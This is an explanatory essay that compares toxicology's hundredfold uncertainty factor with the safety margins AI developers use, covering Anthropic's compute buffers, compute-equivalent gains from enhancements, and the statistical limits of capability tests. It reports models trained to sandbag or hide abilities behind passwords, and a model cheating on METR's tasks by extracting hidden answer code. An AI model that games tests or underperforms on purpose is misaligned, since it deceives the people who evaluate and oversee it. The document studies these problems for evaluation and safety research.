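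The two complaints are mostly about different chemicals, and both can be right. In the analysis that Martin and colleagues consider best founded, a typical chemical tested on rats needs a factor of about 15, which is 4 for body size multiplied by 3.7 for everything else. A factor of 100 is nearly seven times stricter than that chemical needs. This excess is too small to justify talk of several orders of magnitude, at least for the basic factor of 100. For the roughly 15% of chemicals that need the largest factors, 100 is too small. Raising it would protect more people from those chemicals, but would also make the rules for the typical chemical even more excessive.

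*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* calls it a misconception that the factors are arbitrary, and supports this with a quotation about being content with as much precision as a subject allows. That is a reason to accept a rough number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be ten.

### Replacing part of the factor

Toxicologists can avoid this trade-off with better data on a particular chemical, and Renwick's division lets them replace one part of the default factor at a time. For the invented chemical with a harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats, the default factor of 100 is 4 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16. If researchers measure blood levels and find that the same dose per kilogram leads to 1.5 times as much of the chemical in human blood as in rat blood, 1.5 replaces the 4 and the other parts stay the same.

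| Blood level in people relative to rats | Total factor | Permitted dose per kilogram | For a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured (default of 4) | 100 | 0.5 mg | 35 mg |
| Measured at 1.5 | 37.5 | 1.33 mg | 93 mg |
| Measured at 8 | 200 | 0.25 mg | 17.5 mg |

Bennekou and colleagues cite the case of PBDEs, flame retardants that build up in the body. The European agency's experts worked from the amount of the chemical inside the body rather than the amount eaten. The amount in the body already reflects how the animal or person absorbs and excretes the chemical, so they did not need the factor of 4. If the other defaults stay, the total factor falls from 100 to 25. When the harmless dose comes from human studies, the full factor of 10 for species differences is not needed.

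The last row of the table shows a weakness in the system, because a company that expects to measure 8 does better by not measuring. Martin and colleagues argue that a default should describe a reasonable worst case, because companies would then gain by producing data. They don't think the present values are that strict. Bennekou and colleagues say uncertainty factors tend to be conservative, whereas default values such as the 70-kilogram adult are meant to be typical. The evidence on coverage better supports Martin and colleagues on the factor of 100. That factor covers most chemicals but misses one in seven, which is too many for a worst-case value.

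### Rules for using a default

American regulators faced the same problem in many other parts of risk assessment. The US National Research Council, which advises the government, wrote the fullest account of what a default is for, in three reports over 26 years. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of the last report, begins its account with the council's 1983 report, which dealt with "inference guidelines", or written rules for choosing an assumption when the science leaves several open. An agency that chooses in advance cannot pick whichever assumption gives the answer it wants for a particular chemical.

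*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, a 1994 report published by the National Academies, examined how EPA used its defaults. Its committee accepted that the agency needed defaults, but asked it to identify each one openly every time it used one, give the scientific and policy reasons for it, and re-examine it regularly. The committee also wanted more formal criteria for departing from a default, because undocumented case-by-case departures could damage the agency's credibility. It warned that without underlying principles, neither EPA nor the public could judge whether the defaults themselves were wise.

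The committee's members could not agree on what those principles should be. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, spoke for those who wanted every default to be both scientifically plausible and cautious. The opposing view, set out in an appendix to the same National Academies report, was that EPA already chose its defaults this way, and that more caution would mean more value judgements where there should be more science. The disagreement affects how much evidence is needed to depart from a default. An alternative that is only slightly more likely to be true may not justify dropping a default meant partly to protect people, but a default that is simply the best scientific guess should be replaced by any better guess. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, found risk analysts still divided along these lines four years later.

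The council's third report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions* (2009), recommended keeping the defaults unless the evidence for an alternative was clearly superior. It also drew attention to unstated defaults. Suppose a waste site contains ten chemicals and toxicologists have studied only four of them. An analyst who adds up the risks from those four has in effect assumed that the other six pose no risk, even though no one decided this or would defend it. The committee wanted EPA to replace such gaps with stated defaults, which people can at least argue about.

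In any calculation that multiplies factors together, leaving one out is the same as setting it to 1. When the UN's pesticide experts stopped counting mixtures among the reasons for the 100-fold factor, they in effect chose a factor of 1 for mixtures. That factor has had much less scrutiny than the two tenfold factors because it does not appear in the formula.

European assessors now have rules for departing from the hundredfold factor. Bennekou and colleagues specify which part of the factor each kind of measurement replaces, and tell assessors to use reliable chemical-specific data wherever these exist. They allow any other departure as long as the assessor explains the reason. The European agency's scientists say they cannot change the factor for all chemicals on their own, because regulators around the world use it. They have called for an international group to re-examine its basis, 72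 years after Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed it.

Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook had no written rule for which measurements should replace one of its ranges or how strong those measurements had to be. The hundredfold factor originally had no better evidence behind it than those ranges did, but readers of a chemical assessment that follows the European rules can see which parts of the 100 the assessors kept, which they replaced, and why.

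## Compute multiples as a margin for capability that tests miss

AI developers have no default as settled as the toxicologists' factor of 100. The closest they have come is a multiple of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Models generally become more capable as effective compute rises, so a developer can state a margin as the multiple by which effective compute could still increase before a model became dangerous. Anthropic included two such multiples in its 2023 safety policy but had dropped both by July 2026. Researchers have used a similar unit to estimate how much capability people can add to a model after training, and others have since quoted their figures with more confidence than the researchers had.

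### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) would pause training if a model came close to a level of danger for which the company had no safeguards ready. A model might become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also designed the tests to trigger before a model was dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the two points.

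Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and if only the compute rule applies, the next test comes at four times that, or 396 units. This test triggers, and the training run can still grow by about half before it reaches 600. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while the testers worked. It gives no data for either number in its evaluation protocol, but suggests there that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer.

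Anthropic also relied on the buffer in case it released a model and later discovered that its testers had under-elicited it, so that the model could pass the tests for the next danger level. It expected that the buffer would let it avoid withdrawing the model in most such cases. But the interval between tests may already have used up most of the buffer. In the example, the model at 99 units could gain the equivalent of a sixfold increase in compute from better prompts or tools before it became dangerous, but at 396 units it could gain only 1.5-fold. A developer that wants room for both the interval between tests and missed capability has to multiply the two allowances, so a fourfold interval and a fivefold allowance for missed capability would need a twentyfold buffer.

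The sixfold buffer also limited how cautious Anthropic had to be. If a test triggered but Anthropic concluded that the true buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to being dangerous, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

To show that a test has a sixfold buffer, testers have to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would do on it. In an October 2024 entry on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions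 later.

The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline and had used the extra time to improve elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the update clarified in an online discussion that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

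If he was right, the models were safe because they were weak, and that protection shrinks as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the testing schedule from three months to six, and removed the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The company removed the buffer because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently the exact margin it should require. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from real adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would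 change the results.

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval even though it changed how it planned to measure effective compute. In 2023 it gave a general measure of how well a model predicts text as an example. By version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it planned to use performance on material related to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science. A fourfold increase on one measure need not be a fourfold increase on the other, so Anthropic seems to have kept the number more out of custom than calculation. It referred to "the default 4x" in a footnote. It counted the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning and elicitation. It also included some headroom in case someone stole or modified a model after testing, but gave no figure and said the effects were very difficult to estimate.

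| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Margin below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold, as an aim |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Full tests after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated enhancements | No number, only informal forecasts |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | No number |

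Under version 3.4, Anthropic decides for itself which models are significantly more capable. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy has thus moved closer to a safety case, in which the developer must argue for the margin each time.

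### How to express an enhancement as a multiple of compute

Later in 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much people can improve a model after its main training. Their examples included better prompts, web browsers, and software that lets a model carry out a task over many steps as an agent. Because a 5% improvement on one test may represent a larger gain in ability than 5% on another, they converted every improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute.

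They start with a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score on a test. They then add the enhancement and measure the higher score. Next they estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that reached the higher score without the enhancement. The last step is a division:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

If a model with web access does as well as one trained with five times the compute but no web access, the gain is 5. The method assumes that developers trained every model compute-optimally, meaning they balanced model size and training data to get the best score for the compute.

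The paper's summary table includes an entry for step-by-step reasoning. Google's PaLM models came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model). On a set of school mathematics problems, researchers found that the 62-billion-parameter model, when prompted to reason in steps, did better than the 540-billion-parameter model without that prompting. The gain from prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least 540/62, or about 9.

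For another entry, Davidson and colleagues had no such pair of models and had to interpolate. OpenAI researchers had a model produce many solutions to each mathematics problem and used a second model, a verifier, to choose among them. They then improved the verifier by training it on human judgements of every step in a solution, where it had previously learned only from whether the final answer was right. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one, 72% against 52%. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the 8 points are worth

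200^(8 ÷ 20) ≈ 8

times the compute.

Most of these enhancements take little compute to add, with fine-tuning typically using less than 1% of the original training compute. Running the enhanced model can cost much more. Having a verifier choose among 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on one mathematics test, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. That expense would matter far less to someone who needs one dangerous answer than to a company with millions of users.

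The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. These are the largest and smallest results in the paper for five of the enhancements:

| Enhancement | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20, on facts, mathematics and dates | None, on translation | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a database | About 43 | Almost none | Up by less than 10% |
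| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 | About 2 | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 67, on a letter puzzle | 1.2, on exam questions | Up to 10 times |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings | Over 3,900, on following instructions | None, on many language tests | Unchanged |

A model therefore has no single compute-equivalent gain. Nobody has measured the gain on the dangerous task, so stating a margin as one multiple of compute requires assuming that this gain is similar to some average of the gains on the tests. The largest figure in the table is also inflated, because the researchers scored the model on the same human preferences they had trained it on.

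### What the estimates can bear

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results, not their own experiments, and used one paper for each enhancement. Where a benchmark allowed several comparisons, they usually kept the one with the highest gain. They suspected that researchers who publish a new technique tend to test it where it does well. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

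Davidson and colleagues' estimate for step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the choice of data. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved it less than it could have, which made the prompt look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, which they expected to have less of this problem, they got gains of between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. The eighth gave 0.05, which they called meaningless because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, where reasoning in steps helps most. A developer choosing a margin could take 9 from the paper's main table or 1.5 from its appendix.

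The highest estimate in the paper is for Minerva, a PaLM model that Google researchers had fine-tuned on scientific papers. Minerva answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the estimated gain was 1,700 from fine-tuning alone and 1.2 million with repeated answers. On easier problems, it was 5 from fine-tuning alone and 6 with repeated answers. Davidson and colleagues called some of these results implausibly high and concluded that their simple formula for how scores rise with compute did not fit.

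A very high compute-equivalent gain may mean only that more training does little for the test used to measure it. Suppose that doubling the training compute adds only 0.1 points to a score, and that some technique adds 2 points. The technique is then equivalent to 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute, although it has hardly changed the score.

Lower bounds understate the gain, while favourable tests and poorly balanced models overstate it, so a margin based on these figures isn't guaranteed to be conservative. Davidson and colleagues concluded overall that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times the training compute. A sixfold buffer would not cover gains of that size.

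But most of the estimates compare an enhanced model with a bare one, and the margin only has to cover what the testers haven't tried. If they already let the model reason in steps, use tools and choose among several answers, the test result includes those gains. The margin then has to cover the difference between their methods and the best that someone else will find. The estimate for the improved verifier comes closest to measuring this difference, because the original system already had a verifier, and the compute multiple was still about 8. This single result on mathematics problems can hardly support a general default, but it suggests that good elicitation at the time of the test may leave a lot undiscovered. Anthropic left step-by-step reasoning out of some tests, so those results also lacked some of the older gains.

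A developer cannot calculate the combined gain from several techniques by multiplying their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns when people combine techniques on the same task, but few studies had reported both the separate and the combined results.

### How the figures changed in repetition

Davidson and colleagues wrote in their abstract that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. In their longer summary, they wrote "many" instead of "some". Their summary table has estimates for 14 enhancements. The best result for eight of them is equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase in training compute, and the lowest best result is equivalent to about a sixfold increase.

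The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* later described gains comparable to increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". It attributes the figure only to "research", but the source is probably Davidson and colleagues' paper, which uses the same two numbers. That paper gives both numbers as levels that enhancements exceeded, whereas the Institute presents them as the ends of a range, so a reader would reasonably take 20 as roughly the most to expect. A twentyfold margin set on that basis would seem to cover the worst case, but more than half of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' table exceeded 20 on at least one test. The narrower range may still be closer to the truth, because the largest estimates are so doubtful, but the Institute offers no argument for it.

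By contrast, *Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites Davidson and colleagues as empirical research showing that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest estimate in Davidson and colleagues' paper is 1,700 for Minerva's fine-tuning, which comes from the set of results they had partly disowned. Their summary table gives a more cautious "more than 67" for the same fine-tuning on mathematics. "Empirical" is defensible, since the underlying test scores were real, but the thousandfold figure comes from extrapolating a trend line well beyond the models that anyone had tested.

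Goemans and colleagues use the thousandfold figure to suggest what a government might gain by giving a model classified data. Minerva was fine-tuned on scientific papers, which took about 10% as much compute as its original training. That is ten times the limit in Anthropic's first policy, which counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could make it so. The position paper also says that the size of such gains is very hard to estimate, so its argument doesn't depend on the figure. But a risk analyst who took the figure as a default would be using a number 50 times larger than the top of the AI Security Institute's range, and both probably come from the same 2023 survey.

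### Whether a rough multiple is better than none

Davidson and colleagues argued for a safety buffer even though their estimates were weak. Much like thezvi, they reasoned that people will keep finding better ways to use a model after it is tested. They suggested lower pass marks as a practical buffer and gave Anthropic's as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached when the model passed half the tasks. These numbers are also conventions, but testers can apply them without predicting how a larger model would score.

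Stated numbers also let people see when a developer misses them. Anthropic could report being three days late only because its policy specified three months, and it had to admit that one set of tests did not establish the buffer because the policy specified sixfold. When version 2.0 came out, a critic at the non-profit SaferAI objected that Anthropic was replacing precise definitions with descriptions and asking outsiders to trust it. A commenter in an online discussion of the criticism agreed that the new version was vaguer but said that the old one had not really contained precise definitions either. The commenter's point is fair about the buffer, since no one, including Anthropic, could check whether it was sixfold.

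The three-month deadline also did some harm. Anthropic says it was so short that teams ran tests often instead of improving them, even though better elicitation is the most direct way to reduce the capability that tests miss. Outsiders can check whether a company met a deadline more easily than they can judge the quality of its tests, so a company that has promised both may neglect quality.

The case for keeping a number is stronger for the testing interval than for the buffer. Anthropic can count months and measure how much effective compute a new model represents, although the method for measuring compute is still an open research question. The buffer required a forecast that Anthropic could not make. Even without the buffer, staff who conclude that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold have some distance in mind, and an unstated margin is harder to dispute than a stated one. The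 same problem arose at the waste site where four tested chemicals stood in for all ten. A developer could instead publish its best guess with a wide range and say that it was a guess. In 2024 an honest range might have run from less than 2 to more than 20, which would have been more informative than the single figure of 6.

### Gains that training compute does not capture

Goemans and colleagues have a more basic objection to compute multiples. They argue that AI systems increasingly improve through what they call non-model gains, which have little to do with training the underlying model. If so, a margin measured in training compute may be in the wrong unit, however large it is.

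Some of these gains come from inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and combine them. With one such method, researchers made a small open Qwen model perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Neither improvement involved retraining, so a rule that calls for new tests after a fourfold increase in training compute would not have applied.

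Other gains come from the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. Once someone works out how to build such a system, others can copy it cheaply, and a model's developer cannot try every such system before release.

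Agent software can also make the compute-equivalent gain impossible to calculate. The third step of the method is to find how large a bare model would have to be to match the enhanced one. A bare language model of any size cannot operate laboratory equipment or run the code it writes, so C′ does not exist for those tasks, which include some that worry safety researchers most. Davidson and colleagues recognised this problem and left several agent systems without an estimate. They suggested comparing one agent design with another, which would at least measure the gain over what testers already use.

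The old figures may also now be too high for some methods and too low for others. Goemans and colleagues think that simple tools and prompts add less as models become more broadly competent, while complex agent systems may add more when they run on a stronger model. Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. A gain of 9 from asking for step-by-step reasoning is weak evidence about the gain for a model already trained to reason that way, and their 2023 survey could not cover agent systems built in 2025.

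A reasonable defence of training compute as a unit is that the underlying model still limits what any software built on it can do. Goemans and colleagues accept that tests of the model remain necessary and argue only for adding other measures. Anthropic's policies between 2023 and 2025 partly accounted for improvements that did not show up as training compute, by pairing the compute trigger with a limit in months. This assumed that such improvements arrive at a steady rate. The time limit was the same whether or not someone invented a much better agent design in that period.

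Goemans and colleagues propose that testers ask what a particular kind of attacker could get out of the model with a given budget and amount of time. Anthropic had already similarly told testers, in version 2.0, to match the effort of likely adversaries. A developer can then test part of the margin by giving a skilled team an attacker's budget and seeing how far they get. The developer still has to guess how much better a team with the same budget would do a year later. For that, Goemans and colleagues only call for better metrics and forecasts.

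## Measuring how much capability a test misses

When a skilled team attacks a model on its developer's behalf, the team's score can differ from what the model could really achieve for two reasons. The team may have been lucky or unlucky with the tasks it ran, or it may not have found the best way to use the model. In symbols,

best achievable score − observed score = elicitation gap + sampling error

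where the best achievable score is the average the model would reach over endless similar tasks with the best possible prompts, tools and software. Sampling error can be positive or negative. The elicitation gap cannot be negative, since the best way of using a model is at least as good as the team's way. Running more tasks reduces only the sampling error, and the error bar that developers print beside a test score covers nothing else.

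### Error bars and runs of failures

If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. For a model that gets 40% of 300 questions right, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the interval runs from about 34% to 46%.

Test questions are often related, though. Ten may concern the same piece of code, and a model that misreads the code gets all ten wrong. If each group has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 300 questions come in 30 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5. The standard error rises to 6.6 points, the interval widens to between 27% and 53%, and the test gives about as much information as 55 independent questions. Survey statisticians have corrected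 for this for decades, and in 2024 Evan Miller of Anthropic urged AI testers to do the same in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He found that on popular tests the corrected standard error could be more than three times the uncorrected one.

The formula is useless when a model fails every time, because it gives a standard error of zero. That is awkward for safety cases, which often rest on exactly this result. Testers can instead ask how high the true success rate could be before an unbroken run of failures became implausible. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting it to 5% gives

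upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 60 independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.9%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 tries with no successes. The same formula gave the 18% for 15 control-room crews.

A bound of 4.9% may not be very reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The 60 tries may also be less independent than they look. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so 60 failures might come from only ten tasks. If repeated runs of a task always gave the same result, the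 60 tries would count as ten and the bound would be 26%.

The bound also applies only to the way the testers used the model. Suppose a model would succeed in 20% of tries with web access, but the testers withheld it. They may well see all 60 tries fail. Their 4.9% is a fair bound for the model without web access, but an attacker who gave the model web access would succeed at about four times that rate.

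### Trying to close the gap

Testers can measure part of the elicitation gap by trying to close it. They vary the prompts, tools, agent software, number of attempts and token budget (how many tokens, which are words or parts of words, the model may process), and see how far the score rises. But if they try many set-ups and report the best score on the same tasks, that score will be too high. Suppose 20 set-ups would each solve 30% of tasks in the long run, and testers try each one on 50 tasks. If the scores vary independently, the best will be about 42% by luck alone. Testers therefore tune the set-up on development tasks, then fix it and score it once on tasks they have held back.

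The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its research teams to use in this kind of work. Teams establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They watch for differences between the development and final tasks, and for leaks from one to the other. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They also write up failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still changing.

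METR's procedure is similar. Its staff use a small development set to choose agent software and fix spurious failures. METR distinguishes these in its elicitation guidelines from real failures, in which the model lacked the ability. The staff then launch about 1,000 runs on a larger, separate set of tasks and check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

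In February, METR (2026) tested the common suspicion that its general-purpose agent software holds models back. It reran its tasks with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR's simplest software, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and act again. A more elaborate one, Triframe, has copies of the model advise on each step, propose actions and rate them. METR compared the results by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and recalculating the scores. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them. METR also raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

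This is good evidence that METR wasn't missing an easy gain from using the companies' own software, but weaker evidence about how much capability the test misses overall. All four agents are general-purpose, and the tester thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve Claude Code and Codex moderately. The scores also varied so much that METR could have missed a modest difference. Some of the new runs were marked as failures only because the scoring code rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. The tester found these errors by reading runs where the new software had done much worse than the old, and rescored the affected runs.

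### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model, so testers can't check how much of it they have found. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues described password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well on a task if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. With the password, the researchers can measure the true score. They then try to recover the ability without it. A simple measure of their success is

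share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 10% when locked and 50% with the password, and testers without the password raise its score to 42%. They have recovered 80% of the hidden capability. A developer relying on the same testers would understate the model's ability by 8 points.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the locked ability. It could also recover abilities on other tasks, including some locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when they had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, but they thought elicitation might be unreliable in that case.

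*The Elicitation Game*, published by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues in 2025, used a lock that was harder to undo. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published at the end of that year by Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, tested models that a separate team had trained to underperform. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the models' full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, which the researchers counted as a drawback because it made the two kinds of model harder to tell apart. This result is useful to a developer worried about elicitation, because it shows that some ordinary models had an elicitation gap even though nobody had hidden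 anything in them.

So a developer that has only tried prompts has weak grounds for saying that a model lacks an ability. It is less clear how far a good recovery rate carries over to other models. Joshua Clymer, the first author of *Safety Cases*, discusses this in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. The argument that it carries over is inductive. If a method recovers abilities hidden in several different ways, it will probably recover one hidden in a similar way in a real model. But the researchers built all of these models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform on its own might do so through a different mechanism. Clymer doesn't think this matters much if the experiments are varied, because fine-tuning should remove most kinds of underperformance for the same reason, which is that they lower the model's score in training.

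A more fundamental limit, in his view, is that these experiments can show only whether testers recover an ability that someone has already seen. The password restores what the model could do before the researchers locked it, with the methods they had then, so the experiments can't measure what the model might do with agent software that nobody has written yet. Davidson and colleagues tried to express that part of the gap in multiples of training compute. If testers recovered 100% of the locked ability, a developer would know that they can undo concealment but would learn very little about undiscovered methods.

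### METR's time horizon

METR has published more about the uncertainty in its time horizon than most testers do about any measurement. It starts by estimating how long skilled people need for each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

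Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work on its own.

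Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so they already account for correlation within a group. The upper end was so high because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. Lee also reports that David Rein of METR publicly warned readers to take the talk of noise in this result literally.

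Adding more long tasks to a test helps narrow the interval around its estimate. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long humans take for only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a different problem overshadowed the sampling error. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids, and in one case Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with those runs:

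| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three measurements robust, and it regards any result above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. Both 71 and 270 hours lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. That interval is valid only if cheating counts as failure, and resampling the tasks cannot show whether it should. When a model copies an answer, the run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task. Discarding these runs isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

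METR still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well have been correct, but it relied mainly on expert opinion and only a little on the measurement. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, in which case part of the problem is elicitation.

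Other doubts about the time horizon are much smaller. In March METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its software had included a penalty that favoured gentle slopes. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a gentler slope reaches 50% further out, at lengths where there are few tasks to contradict it. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices, with these results:

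| Source of doubt | Effect on the 50% horizon | Included in METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Penalty removed in March 2026 | Down by up to 20% | No |
| Other shapes of curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | No |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most | No |
| Errors in the human times | Down by perhaps 30% for the strongest models, possibly 0% to 60% | No |
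| The companies' own agent software | No significant difference for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 | No |
| Counting cheating as success | Up more than 23-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol | No |

Most of these choices leave the result within the interval, which is somewhat reassuring about the statistics, but they can have odd effects. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, including those it had failed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the best-fitting curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks.

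The human times are partly expert judgement. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. In the nuclear engineers' terms, the spread METR assumed for these estimates corresponds to an error factor of about 5.6, compared with about 3.6 for a single timed attempt by a person. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths testers overestimated, so the measured horizons of the strongest models are too high.

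Nearly all the modelling errors METR examined inflate the estimates, so the published horizons of the strongest models probably overstate what those models can do on these tasks. That overstatement is conservative for a safety case. The elicitation gap has the opposite effect, and METR's tests of agent software are too narrow to show whether it is smaller than the 30% or 40% that the other corrections would remove. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), has complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

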